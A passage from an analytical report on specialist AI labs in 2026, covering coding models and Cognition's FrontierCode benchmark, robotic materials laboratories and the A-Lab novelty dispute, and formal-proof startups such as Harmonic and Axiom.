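Grok 4.6 followed on August 12. It scored 61 on Artificial Analysis' general index, level with GPT-5.6 Sol and one point behind Claude Fable 5, according to 9to5Mac. Its coding results were more mixed. The technology site tbreak lists 69.9% on CursorBench 3.2, close to Fable's 70.5%, but 65.9% on DeepSWE, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73%. On Terminal-Bench, Grok scored 26% and GPT-5.6 Sol 34.6%. Grok again did best on CursorBench, its own developers' benchmark. It cost $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

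The companies have since released Grok 4.7, with a larger base model and a longer run of reinforcement learning on tasks that take many hours. Cursor reports a score of 48.6% on CursorBench 4.1. Cursor regularly replaces the benchmark's tasks with harder ones, so this score does not mean that the model is worse than Grok 4.6.

On November 30, SpaceX renamed the Cursor editor Grok Build, a name it already used for its command-line coding tool. Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reported that the editor keeps Cursor's agent harness. The harness now also runs the command-line tool, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026). Users can still choose models from Anthropic, Google and several open-weight developers, and OpenAI has extended their access to its models past the original November 12 cutoff.

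Cursor's history is mixed evidence on whether a specialist lab can reach the frontier. By doing its own training on an open base model, Cursor came within a few points of the best general models at coding. To improve further, it joined a general lab and began helping to build general models.

### Cognition and FrontierCode

Cognition also added model training to an existing product business. In July 2025 it bought Windsurf, a code editor that competed with Cursor, days after Google had hired Windsurf's chief executive and licensed its technology. Windsurf had already released the SWE-1 family of coding models, and Cognition continued the line with SWE-1.5, which came out on the same day as Cursor's first Composer model. Cognition made choices similar to Cursor's, starting from an open model, training it with reinforcement learning in its own product's harness, and emphasizing speed.

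In June 2026 Cognition published a benchmark that addresses a weakness in both companies' training methods. Suppose an agent corrects `median` but also rewrites three unrelated functions and adds no test for lists of even length. The hidden tests would pass, but the program's maintainers would probably send the change back. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by METR in which models with high benchmark scores often produced changes that maintainers would not accept.

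FrontierCode has 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 of the projects' maintainers wrote the tasks, spending over 40 hours on each, and decided which faults would make them reject a change. A solution with any of these faults scores zero. Other solutions get a weighted score for correctness, tests, style and keeping to the task. The instructions are about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, so the agent has to infer much of what the maintainer wants.

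The leading models did poorly at first. On the 50 hardest tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 13.4%, GPT-5.5 6.3% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 4.7%. On all 150, Opus scored 51.8%. GPT-5.5 used as little as a quarter of Opus's tokens, so it may have been better value for some work. By Cognition's own measurement, FrontierCode accepts bad solutions 81% less often than SWE-Bench Pro does. Any benchmark that scores style depends on somebody's taste, but real projects also accept or reject changes according to their maintainers' taste.

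The best open model, Kimi K2.6, scored 3.8% on the hardest tasks, less than a third of Opus's score. It did relatively better on the whole set, scoring 37%. Open models therefore seemed further behind at writing code that a maintainer would accept than older benchmarks suggested. A company that builds on open weights has to make up that difference through its own training, and a reward based only on passing tests doesn't train the model on the other qualities a maintainer looks for.

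Cognition's competitors soon began using the benchmark. In August, SpaceXAI published results for Grok 4.6 on FrontierCode 1.1, where it scored 61.3% and Fable 5 scored 63.6%.

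## Periodic Labs and Lila Sciences: AI with their own laboratories

Periodic Labs and Lila Sciences work on problems where progress depends on experiments, the kind Poolside now expects to be most valuable. They have built laboratories where robots run experiments that models help choose, and the results go back to the models.

### One compound through the loop

A-Lab, run by the University of California, Berkeley, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, is an example of such a closed loop. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes each step. One of the lab's targets was CaFe₂P₂O₉, a compound of calcium, iron, phosphorus and oxygen.

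The first step in the loop is to propose candidate materials. At A-Lab, a screening program took its candidates from the Materials Project, a public database of calculated crystal structures. At Periodic, a language model reads the literature and helps narrow down the candidates, according to the investment research profile *Periodic Labs* (Maini, 2026).

Next comes simulation. Density functional theory, a standard method for approximating how electrons behave in a solid, gives the energy of the proposed crystal. Researchers compare it with the best alternative that the same atoms could form:

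*d* = *E*(compound) − *E*(best mixture of other compounds)

The compound should be stable if *d* is negative, but if *d* is positive, its atoms could reach a lower energy by separating into the mixture. The lowest energies available at every composition form the convex hull, so a stable compound is described as "on the hull". A-Lab accepted only targets on the hull or less than 10 millielectronvolts (meV) per atom above it. It also rejected anything likely to react with air, because its robots work in open air.

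A model trained on 33,343 published recipes then suggests up to five sets of starting powders, mostly by finding known compounds that resemble the target. A second model predicts the heating temperature. A robot weighs the powders, mixes them with ethanol and small ceramic balls for nine minutes, and dries the mixture in a crucible. Another robot loads the crucible into a furnace, which holds the predicted temperature for four hours. After the sample cools, the robots grind it and put it in an X-ray machine.

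X-rays scatter from the layers of atoms in a crystal at angles that depend on the spacing between the layers, so each crystal structure produces a characteristic pattern of peaks. A mixture shows the peaks of all its ingredients. A neural network identifies which compounds are probably present, and a second program adjusts the fit and estimates how much of each the sample contains. A-Lab stops if the target makes up more than half of the sample and otherwise tries another recipe.

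With CaFe₂P₂O₉, the starting powders could first turn into two other phosphates, FePO₄ and Ca₃(PO₄)₂. These are nearly as stable as the target, so only 8 meV per atom was left to drive the last step. A-Lab's planning program looked for starting powders that would avoid them and found a route through CaFe₃P₃O₁₃:

2 CaFe₃P₃O₁₃ + CaO → 3 CaFe₂P₂O₉

This step has a driving force of 77 meV per atom, and the new route raised the yield by about 70%.

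A-Lab added each reaction it observed to a database, which had 88 entries by the end, and used these entries to rule out recipes that would fail in the same way. Periodic instead wants to use reinforcement learning (RL), with the measurement as a reward for updating a language model's parameters. Its founders say that "nature is our RL environment".

People still do much of the work. At A-Lab, researchers chose the final 57 targets from 146 candidates based on which starting powders were easy to get. Staff load the powders and crucibles, clean the sample holders, and analyze X-ray patterns by hand when the software fits them poorly. The stations had an average fault rate of about 3.9% over a year and a half. When a rack jams at night, a graduate student gets an alert and tries to fix the problem remotely, according to Sisson's *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*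 (2026).

### GNoME and the surplus of candidates

Simulation has produced far more proposals than laboratories can test. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) describes GNoME, a Google DeepMind project led by Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who later co-founded Periodic. GNoME's neural networks represent a crystal as a graph of connected atoms and predict its energy much faster than a full simulation can. Starting from 48,000 known stable crystals, the project found 2.2 million structures below the existing hull. Each stable addition can lower the hull and push other structures above it, so about 380,000 remained as stable candidates.

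Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, welcomed the approach but found little evidence that the proposed compounds were at once new, credible and useful. According to *Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery* (2026), predicted materials now outnumber synthesized ones by orders of magnitude, and automated equipment has not much changed the overall rate of discovery.

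A recent experiment suggests how many such predictions fail. In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) tried to make 34 compounds that at least one of three large public databases listed as stable or nearly stable.

| Result | Compounds |
|---|---|
| Predicted structure formed | 6 |
| A different ordered structure formed | 2 |
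| Atoms of different elements mixed on the same sites | 11 |
| Sample separated into several compounds | 11 |
| Unresolved | 4 |

Only three of the six in the first row were clearly new compounds. The team melted its samples in an electric arc, a fast and cheap method, so some of the other targets might form under different conditions. The targets also came from databases other than GNoME's own list. Still, the result is a warning to any company that uses simulated energy as a reward, because a model could be rewarded many times without proposing anything a laboratory can make.

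Some of the failures were predictable. A separate model had estimated, from the chemical formula alone, how likely each compound was to have mixed atoms. It gave nine of the ten disordered versions of predicted structures a better than even chance of mixing, and the three new compounds about a one in five chance. Choosing a well-understood family of compounds may help even more. One earlier group that did this made 15 of its 16 targets, while another group, working on sulfides and selenides, made none of 15. A specialist lab could therefore gain an advantage by learning which predictions to trust.

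### The dispute over A-Lab

The A-Lab and GNoME papers both appeared on November 29, 2023, and Cubuk co-authored both. The A-Lab paper originally reported that the lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

Leeman and colleagues reviewed the published X-ray data and concluded that none of the 41 materials was new. According to Di Gianluca and colleagues' summary of that analysis, about two thirds of the samples were more likely known, disordered versions of the predicted compounds, and other chemists had already reported most of the rest. Other groups reached similar conclusions.

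Ordered and disordered compounds are easy to confuse. A simulation might predict a crystal in which molybdenum and iridium atoms occupy separate, regularly repeating sites. If the atoms instead share those sites at random, the crystal has the same formula and most of the same X-ray peaks, but it lacks a few faint peaks that come from the regular arrangement. Di Gianluca's team looked for one of these peaks in its sample of Hf₂MoIr and did not find it. A program that focuses on the strong peaks could easily report that the prediction had succeeded.

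A-Lab's team (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues) replied in early 2026 with a formal *Author Correction*. They explain that by "new" they had meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. They also reanalyzed the X-ray patterns by hand, and reviewers checked the work. This confirmed 36 of the remaining 40 successes and left four inconclusive, so the corrected result is 36 of 57 targets, or 63%. The corrected paper counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success, because the databases can represent only ordered structures.

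The correction largely concedes the point about novelty. Whether the remaining 36 are successes depends on how success is defined, since the critics regard a disordered compound as a different material from the one predicted. A-Lab did show that robots could turn a list of formulas into powders and improve some recipes with little supervision, which is useful even if the powders are not discoveries. However, the review article *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery* still repeats the original claim of 41 new compounds.

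The choice of definition would strongly affect training. If a verifier accepts both arrangements, it does not reward the model for distinguishing them, just as a lenient software test can reward a faulty `median` function. Disorder can change the properties that make a material useful, so the distinction matters in practice as well as for deciding who gets credit for a discovery.

### Periodic Labs

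Liam Fedus and Cubuk founded Periodic Labs in May 2025. Fedus studied physics, helped create ChatGPT and led post-training at OpenAI. Cubuk told Physics Today that he had found it hard to build a laboratory inside a large software company and that "theory and simulations are not enough" (*Ekin Dogus Cubuk runs a startup to accelerate physics R&D using AI*, 2026).

In 机器之心's *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026), an article about a podcast interview, Fedus explains why a laboratory is needed. Two groups can perform the same experiment and reach different conclusions, published papers omit important experimental details, and failed attempts are rarely reported. Maini says even the reported energies needed to form common compounds are too noisy to predict the next compound well. Periodic therefore wants to produce its own measurements under consistent conditions.

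Periodic's main goal is a superconductor that works at higher temperatures than existing ones. Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but they have to be cold. The founders cite around 135 kelvin, or −138 °C, as the highest temperature at which one has worked at normal pressure. Periodic began with powders because many superconductors and magnets can be made by mixing and heating them, and because robots need little skill to do this. Cubuk has compared the work to that of coffee-making robots in airports.

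Periodic also works for manufacturers. SiliconANGLE's *Periodic Labs raises $300M to accelerate scientific research with AI* (2025) quotes the company as saying it was helping a chipmaker with heat problems by training agents to interpret the chipmaker's experimental data. By March 2026, Periodic reportedly had several customers in the semiconductor industry and some revenue. This business can grow before Periodic discovers anything, since customers may value understanding their existing data sooner.

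Investors have paid mostly for the founders' plan and reputation. Andreessen Horowitz led Periodic's $300 million seed round in September 2025, which valued the company at $1.3 billion. Its partner Anjney Midha argued in *Investing in Periodic Labs* (2025) that AI models were still "terrible at physics, chemistry" and other physical sciences, despite their progress in mathematics and code. In March 2026 Periodic was reportedly discussing another $500 million at a valuation of $7 billion, though nobody had confirmed the round by June. That valuation would be about four times the June market value of Recursion, the drug discovery company that bought Exscientia.

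Periodic released its first model, Neon, in September 2026. Neon has about a trillion parameters, and Periodic post-trained it on data from its own laboratory to interpret X-ray patterns, the step that caused A-Lab so much trouble. Neon scored higher than OpenAI's general model GPT-6 Astra on a benchmark that Periodic built. This is the company's clearest measured result, but the benchmark may resemble Neon's training data, much as CursorBench resembles the work Composer learned from. A more convincing test would use samples from other laboratories, including some in which only the faint peaks reveal disorder.

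Periodic's experience with its first small laboratory also helps explain Neon. Fedus says the laboratory's scientists soon had more data than they could understand and asked for help. The company also had trouble recording the purpose and circumstances of each experiment, without which old data is hard to use. It tried having scientists wear GoPro cameras, which they disliked, and then switched to voice notes and uploaded lab notebooks.

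### Lila Sciences and newer companies

Flagship Pioneering, a firm that creates biotechnology companies, started Lila in 2023. Lila wants to build what it calls "scientific superintelligence" and runs automated laboratories for the life sciences, chemistry and materials. It raised $200 million in March 2025 and $350 million that October, at a valuation of more than $1.3 billion.

On December 1, 2026, Amazon announced that it would spend up to $100 million on a program called Discovery Labs, Newsroom America reported. Amazon's researchers will use Lila's AI and robots to test coolants, fuels, packaging and quantum materials. Lila will not necessarily receive all of that money. Still, a large company's wish to use Lila's laboratories is better commercial evidence than a valuation, though the scientific results are still to come.

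Lila's breadth could raise its set-up costs, because a robot that prepares cells cannot simply switch to testing fuels. It also lets Lila sell to more kinds of customers, and its models might learn something in one field that helps in another. However, Periodic's founders say it is uncertain how well a model trained on superconductors would do even with magnets, a closely related subject.

Investors have backed similar plans. Radical AI raised $55 million in 2025 for automated materials laboratories in Brooklyn and has a US Air Force contract to look for alloys for hypersonic flight. In October 2026 Kevin Weil, OpenAI's former head of science, launched Warp Sciences with $215 million to automate drug chemistry that American companies now send to China, according to Stanciuc's *Ex-OpenAI science head Kevin Weil launches Warp Sciences with $215M* (2026).

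### Rewards per day

A-Lab tested 353 recipes in 17 days, or about 21 a day. The main limit was its four furnaces, which each hold up to eight samples. Heating samples to 1,000 °C and holding them there for four hours takes about seven hours in total, and then they have to cool. If every furnace ran full twice a day, A-Lab could process 64 samples a day. The X-ray machine needs eight minutes per scan, so it could handle up to 180 a day.

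A coding cluster might run 3,000 containers at once, in line with the "several thousand" on Poolside's platform. If each attempt takes ten minutes, each container completes 144 attempts a day.

| System | Assumption | Scored attempts per day |
|---|---|---|
| A-Lab, actual | 353 recipes in 17 days | 21 |
| A-Lab, furnaces full | 32 samples, twice a day | 64 |
| Thin-film laboratory | Estimated output per workday | 216 |
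| 100 laboratories like A-Lab | 21 recipes each | 2,100 |
| Coding cluster | 3,000 containers, 10 minutes each | 432,000 |

The coding cluster gets about 20,000 times as many rewards as A-Lab did in the same time. If each coding attempt took an hour, it would still get more than 3,000 times as many. A training run that needed 10,000 scored attempts would take the cluster about half an hour and A-Lab 16 months. Sisson reports that A-Lab now works at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher, but it is still far slower than a test suite.

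The comparison exaggerates the difference in what a model can learn. A software test may return only a pass or a fail, while an X-ray pattern can show which compounds formed and in what amounts. A-Lab's record of reactions let it skip up to 80% of the possible recipes for some targets. Once researchers know what a sample contains, a model can also practice reading its stored pattern thousands of times without another experiment. This may be one reason Periodic's first model interprets patterns instead of proposing superconductors.

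Simulation can supply many more rewards, but it introduces errors. A-Lab failed to make La₅Mn₅O₁₆ and kept getting LaMnO₃, a well-known compound that the simulation wrongly predicted to be highly unstable. A model trained on rewards from that simulation would learn the same error. The most practical approach is probably to train mainly on simulations and existing data, and use the laboratory's few measurements to correct them.

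### Why the loop is hard to speed up

A laboratory cannot make atoms move through a solid much faster at a given temperature, even if it buys more furnaces. Slow reactions affected 11 of A-Lab's 17 failed targets. When researchers reground some of the failed samples by hand and heated them to higher temperatures, two more targets formed. Longer heating would probably also have produced purer samples, but the lab would have run fewer experiments.

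A poor result can also be hard to interpret. The robots weighed out the right amounts of ingredients for CaCr₂P₂O₉, but every attempt to make it failed because the ingredients containing phosphorus evaporated in the furnace. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single reward cannot distinguish a badly chosen experiment from one that went wrong in practice. A model might abandon a good compound because of a leaking container. Repeating the experiment or using a second kind of measurement would help, but both reduce the number of new experiments.

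The robots' abilities limit what a laboratory can look for. A-Lab excluded sulfides because they were hard to handle, and mercury because it is toxic. The superconductor that holds the founders' 135-kelvin record contains mercury, so A-Lab would not have tried it. High temperatures and multi-stage procedures are especially hard to automate on a large scale, according to *Generative design of inorganic materials* (2026).

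AI may reduce the work of teaching robots new procedures. In *Self-Building Labs*, Bai, Zhao and colleagues describe agents that write the controls for laboratory equipment, practice in simulation and then refine the movements on real machines. Their system carried out a 19-stage experiment that made tiny light-emitting crystals in 96 wells. People set the goals and approved the plans. The reaction still took eight hours at 60 °C.

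Even a successful sample needs much more work before it becomes a product. At A-Lab, a sample could count as successful when the target made up just over half of the powder. An X-ray pattern also does not show whether a material superconducts, so researchers must cool it and measure its electrical and magnetic behavior. The powder method produces several grams at a time, enough for tests in simple devices. But a chipmaker may need a thin, nearly perfect film that survives every later step in the factory, at a price it will pay. Zymergen's Hyaline failed at this stage. Ceramics that superconduct in liquid nitrogen have existed since 1987, yet most hospital MRI scanners still use a metal alloy that needs much colder liquid helium, largely because the alloy is easier to make into wire.

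## Harmonic, Axiom and Math Inc.: AI for formal proof

Checking a formal proof takes minutes at most, much less time than checking a result in materials research. Three startups set out to use this advantage. Tudor Achim and Vlad Tenev, who also runs the trading firm Robinhood, founded Harmonic in 2023. Carina Hong founded Axiom Math in 2025, and Math Inc.'s founders include Christian Szegedy, formerly of Google and xAI. All three work mainly in Lean.

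### A theorem in three lines

The corrected `median` function averages the two middle numbers of a list with an even number of items, and that average should lie between them. Three lines of Lean are enough to state and prove this for whole numbers:

```
theorem between (a b : Nat) (h : a ≤ b) :
    a ≤ (a + b) / 2 ∧ (a + b) / 2 ≤ b := by
  constructor <;> omega
```

The first line introduces two whole numbers and the assumption that *a* is no larger than *b*. The second line is the claim, where ∧ means "and". The third line is the proof. `constructor` splits the claim into its two halves, and `omega`, an automatic procedure for whole-number arithmetic, proves each half.

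The proof covers every pair, while a test suite would try only a handful. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that formal proof suits language models well because a made-up step does no harm, since the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. The checker is a small, verified program, so it is "virtually impossible to sneak an invalid proof past" it.

That makes Lean an excellent source of rewards, but a lab still has to close two loopholes. Lean users can write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, and they can add axioms, which need no proof. Harmonic counts a problem as solved only if the proof has no gaps and no unsound axioms.

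### Getting the statement right

The example above has a flaw that Lean will not report. Division of whole numbers in Lean rounds down, so (1 + 2) / 2 is 1, while the median of [1, 2] is 1.5. The theorem is true, but it is about rounded averages. A worse mistake would be to add the assumption *b* < *a*, which contradicts the existing assumption. Any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so a model could be rewarded for proving a theorem that applies to no numbers.

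Something similar happened in November 2025, when Harmonic's system, Aristotle, proved problem 124 from the mathematician Paul Erdős in Lean by itself. Mathematicians soon pointed out that it had proved an easier version than one in an earlier paper, which remained open. Erdős often left such details unclear. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects the problems, had to work out the most sensible version of many of them, according to Quanta Magazine (2026).

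The cryptography company Succinct had the same difficulty when it used Claude to verify one of its protocols. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that the definitions and theorem statements were harder to write than the proofs. People had to compare every line of the definitions and statements with the original paper, and much of the time went into making Claude's definitions readable.

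A training program needs far more formal statements than people can translate by hand. *Aristotle* (Achim, Best and colleagues, 2025) describes Harmonic's solution, in which a model translates each informal statement, Lean reports errors such as undefined terms, and the model corrects them. Where the data includes an informal proof, another model checks whether the formal version is faithful to it. This check can be wrong, so mistranslations can still end up in the training data. When Harmonic entered its Aristotle system in a competition, people translated the problems.

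### How the systems search for a proof

Google DeepMind showed with AlphaProof in 2024 that reinforcement learning with Lean could solve hard problems. AlphaProof and a separate geometry program together scored 28 out of 42 points at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best high school students, one point short of a gold medal. AlphaProof took up to three days to solve some of the problems.

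Aristotle uses a similar search. Each Lean state consists of a goal and the assumptions available for proving it. A language model proposes several next steps, each a fragment of Lean code, and Lean runs them and rejects the invalid ones. Valid steps lead to new states, and the same model estimates how likely each state is to lead to a proof. The program merges routes that reach the same state to avoid repeating work.

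The program then has to decide which step to explore further. Aristotle uses a variant of a formula known from game-playing programs such as AlphaZero. In its standard form, each step gets a score:

*score* = *Q* + *c* × *P* × √*N* / (1 + *n*)

*Q* is the average estimate of success after this step, and *P* is how strongly the model favored the step at the start. *N* counts all visits to the state, *n* counts visits to this step, and *c* sets how much the program explores. Suppose *c* = 1 and *N* = 16. Step A has *Q* = 0.4, *P* = 0.75 and 14 visits, so it scores 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. Step B has *Q* = 0.3, *P* = 0.25 and 2 visits, so it scores 0.3 + 0.33 = 0.63. The program tries B next, even though A has the higher average estimate, because B has had far fewer visits.

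A step such as `constructor` produces two goals and succeeds only if the program proves both. Aristotle therefore picks the most promising step and works on the hardest resulting goal, so that it wastes no time on the easy one if the hard one turns out to be impossible. It can also try to prove a goal's negation, which quickly eliminates false goals.

Search alone is too slow for long proofs, so Aristotle first writes an informal proof in ordinary language. It breaks the proof into lemmas (smaller results with short proofs), translates their statements into Lean, and passes them to the search. If an attempt fails, it keeps the lemmas it proved and replaces or subdivides the others. One informal draft for an Olympiad problem confused a sequence that falls once with one that keeps falling. Aristotle found and fixed the error while formalizing the argument.

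Harmonic takes the proofs that the search finds, filters out trivial ones, and trains the model to propose the steps in the rest. It also turns the proof of each intermediate goal into a separate training example, so one long proof provides many. On very hard problems, Aristotle also trains during the attempt. It tries the problem and its lemmas, updates its parameters on the results, and tries again. Harmonic found that this solved some problems that the original model could not solve with the same amount of search.

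### What the three firms have proved

At the July 2025 Olympiad, Aristotle solved five of the six problems in Lean, enough for a gold medal. It used a model with more than 200 billion parameters and ran many copies of the lemma process in parallel. Aristotle has also proved theorems that were missing from Mathlib, Lean's main public library, and found four false exercises in a textbook by the mathematician Terence Tao.

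Harmonic now offers Aristotle to outside users. *Using Aristotle API for AI-Assisted Theorem Proving in Lean 4* (2026) is a case study on a 2009 Olympiad problem. In *Positivity and negativity for h-bases for n* (2026), a number theory paper, Aristotle found and verified the first proofs of some of the results. One of the mathematicians then studied its arguments and wrote new proofs using some of the same methods. This is useful research, but the problems are far from the most famous open ones.

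Axiom's first major test was the December 2025 Putnam, an American competition for university students. Its system, AxiomProver, eventually proved all twelve problems in Lean, eight of them within the time allowed. In February 2026 Axiom announced solutions to four open research problems.

Math Inc. has concentrated on formalization, the translation of known proofs into Lean. In September 2025 it announced that its agent, Gauss, had formalized a strong version of the prime number theorem, which estimates how many primes lie below a given number. Tao and Alex Kontorovich had set this challenge in January 2024, and human volunteers had completed only part of it. Gauss took three weeks and produced about 25,000 lines of Lean. In early 2026 the agent completed formal proofs of the densest sphere packings in 8 and 24 dimensions, based on work by the Fields medalist Maryna Viazovska and her colleagues.

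Axiom's largest project, in October 2026, was to formalize the classification of the finite simple groups. A group is a set of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same, and the finite simple groups are the units from which all finite groups are built. About 100 mathematicians had taken roughly 15,000 pages to prove that their list of these groups was complete. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how its staff directed dozens of AI agents that rewrote the proof in Lean in 24 days. The result has 43.1 million lines, about 1,700 times as many as Gauss's proof from a year earlier.

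The work exposed 34 noteworthy problems in the published record, the most serious of which concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. According to Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a key claim in a 1986 proof fails for one group. AxiomProver and two specialists, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, closed the gap with a new theorem. Cook (2026) writes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the published proof was wrong but the theorem is true.

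A mathematician who wants to rely on the result needs to check only the final statement and the definitions behind it, not all 43.1 million lines. Defining the more exotic groups correctly is still a substantial job.

In November Axiom also released a Lean version of the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,500 pages on algebraic geometry. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* calls it the largest integrated library of formal mathematics, with about 16 million lines. Its value depends on reuse, since a mathematician or an AI agent can import its theorems instead of proving them again. This should make new results in the field much easier to check. A mistake in a definition could do more damage than a mistake in a single theorem, because every proof that uses the definition would be affected.

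### The general labs' results

The specialists never had a clear lead in solving problems. At the 2025 Olympiad, OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved the same five problems as Aristotle, with solutions written in ordinary language and graded by human judges. OpenAI used a general-purpose reasoning model. The Chinese company ByteDance also reached gold-medal level, with proofs in Lean. Its system writes a whole proof and then revises it, so step-by-step search was not essential.

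For a few months, the two kinds of system complemented each other. When GPT-5.2 Pro settled the 1975 Erdős question about products of binomial numbers in January 2026, the user who had posed it used Aristotle to formalize the proof in Lean. By the summer, OpenAI no longer needed such help. On August 1, Willison described OpenAI's solutions to ten problems whose main results had not improved for at least a decade. According to OpenAI's announcement, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the same model that found the solutions then formalized them.

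General labs produced nearly all of the best-known results of 2026:

| Month | Result | System |
|---|---|---|
| May | Erdős's unit distance conjecture disproved | OpenAI internal model |
| May | Nine more Erdős problems settled, with Lean proofs | Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus |
| August | Ten long-standing problems solved, with Lean proofs | OpenAI's Astra |
| September | Fermat's Last Theorem formalized | Anthropic's Claude |
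| October | 372 results on open problems | OpenAI internal model |
| October | Classification of finite simple groups formalized | Axiom's AxiomProver |
| November | Riemann hypothesis proved | Levent Alpöge with internal Claude models |

The unit distance conjecture proposes a limit on how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. It had stumped mathematicians for decades, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. AlphaProof Nexus is a specialized system, but it belongs to a general lab and can draw on that lab's models and computing.

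OpenAI's October release had the widest range. 机器之心 reported that it contained 722 manuscripts in 17 fields. Almost all of the 372 results came from a single agent given a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Aristotle, by contrast, uses a purpose-built search.

Leech, Fraser and Grietzer examined the release within days in *On mass-produced math* (2026). The model made progress on 372, or roughly 9%, of the about 4,000 open problems OpenAI had given it. Of those 372, 63% were classed as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Leech and colleagues estimate that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. If each failed attempt cost about as much, the total was between $400,000 and $4 million. Harmonic or Axiom could afford that, but they evidently did not have as good a model.

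Only 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, which leaves more than 200 for people to check. Three manuscripts were soon withdrawn, and 14 others needed repairs. Even for the results with Lean proofs, nobody had confirmed by October 10 that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI, Anthropic and the Simons Foundation have since committed $15 million to help mathematicians evaluate AI research, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026).

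djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, measured the wider change by ranking open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months before December 2026, more than in the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. Some people had suspected that AI was mainly good at finding counterexamples, which can be easier than a general proof. But among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

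Specialists did better in formalization, though general labs also work in this field. *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that Claude formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, using 13 million lines. That is 1.2 million lines a day, compared with 1.8 million for Axiom's group theory project. Line counts are a crude measure, since a clumsy proof can be longer than a good one, but the two efforts were clearly of the same order of magnitude. Axiom's project was larger and had to deal with a gap in the literature, so a specialist was at least level with the general labs in formalization in late 2026.

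### Proofs about software

Software companies have far more money to spend on proofs than mathematicians do. If someone can state a program's intended behavior as a theorem, a model can try to prove that the program behaves that way. Such proofs used to be extremely expensive. Verifying the seL4 operating system kernel, for example, took 20 person-years.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a joint project with Theorem, a small company that specializes in formal methods. The two companies began with fuzz tests, which feed a program many random inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude turned these tests into theorems about every possible input up to a set size, then proved them. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports that the project covered 123 open-source libraries and produced 180 million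 lines of proof.

These proofs are in Rocq, another proof language, and apply to the compiled machine code. A typical program had 18,000 instructions and needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 per instruction, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). When a theorem was false, the failed proof often led Claude to a bug. Claude found hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

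A proof that the `median` function never crashes would not show that it returns the right answer. The original version crashes on an empty list because it tries to read an item that does not exist, and an attempt at the proof would fail and reveal this. Once a programmer had fixed the crash, the proof would succeed even if the function still returned 3 for [1, 3]. To rule out that error, someone has to define what a median is. Anthropic's guarantees cover only 239 specific entry points, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a simplified model of the processor and operating system, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

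Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, conclude that because proofs have become easy to produce, the difficulty now lies in specification, which means stating what the software should do and under which assumptions. They have an interest in this conclusion because they work for Runtime Verification, which sells specification expertise, but Succinct's experience with Claude supports it.

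### What the specialists still offer

Mathematicians who only want a hard problem solved now have good reason to try a general lab's model first, as general labs are overtaking specialists in other areas too. The best product the specialists have left is probably assurance that answers from other labs' models are correct. OpenAI's October release alone left more than 200 results without complete formal proofs. A firm that can formalize them quickly and show that each formal statement means what the mathematician intended would be doing work that general labs have so far only partly done.

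It may not be able to charge much for this. Claude can already formalize a proof as long as that of Fermat's Last Theorem, and general models should also get better at comparing a formal statement with the original. Axiom has published the libraries that might have given it a lasting advantage, so competitors can build on them too. It still has experience organizing such projects, and its staff and advisers include mathematicians who can judge whether a definition is right. Harmonic has a tool that researchers already use, and its search may still be cheaper for some kinds of problem, although no recent public comparison settles this.

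Investors valued Harmonic and Axiom highly, but they did so before the general labs' biggest successes, so the valuations are a poor guide to what the companies would be worth now. Harmonic had raised $295 million by November 2025, when its latest round valued it at $1.45 billion. Axiom raised $64 million in 2025 and another $200 million in March 2026, at a valuation of about $1.6 billion. It planned to extend its work from mathematics to checking AI-written code.

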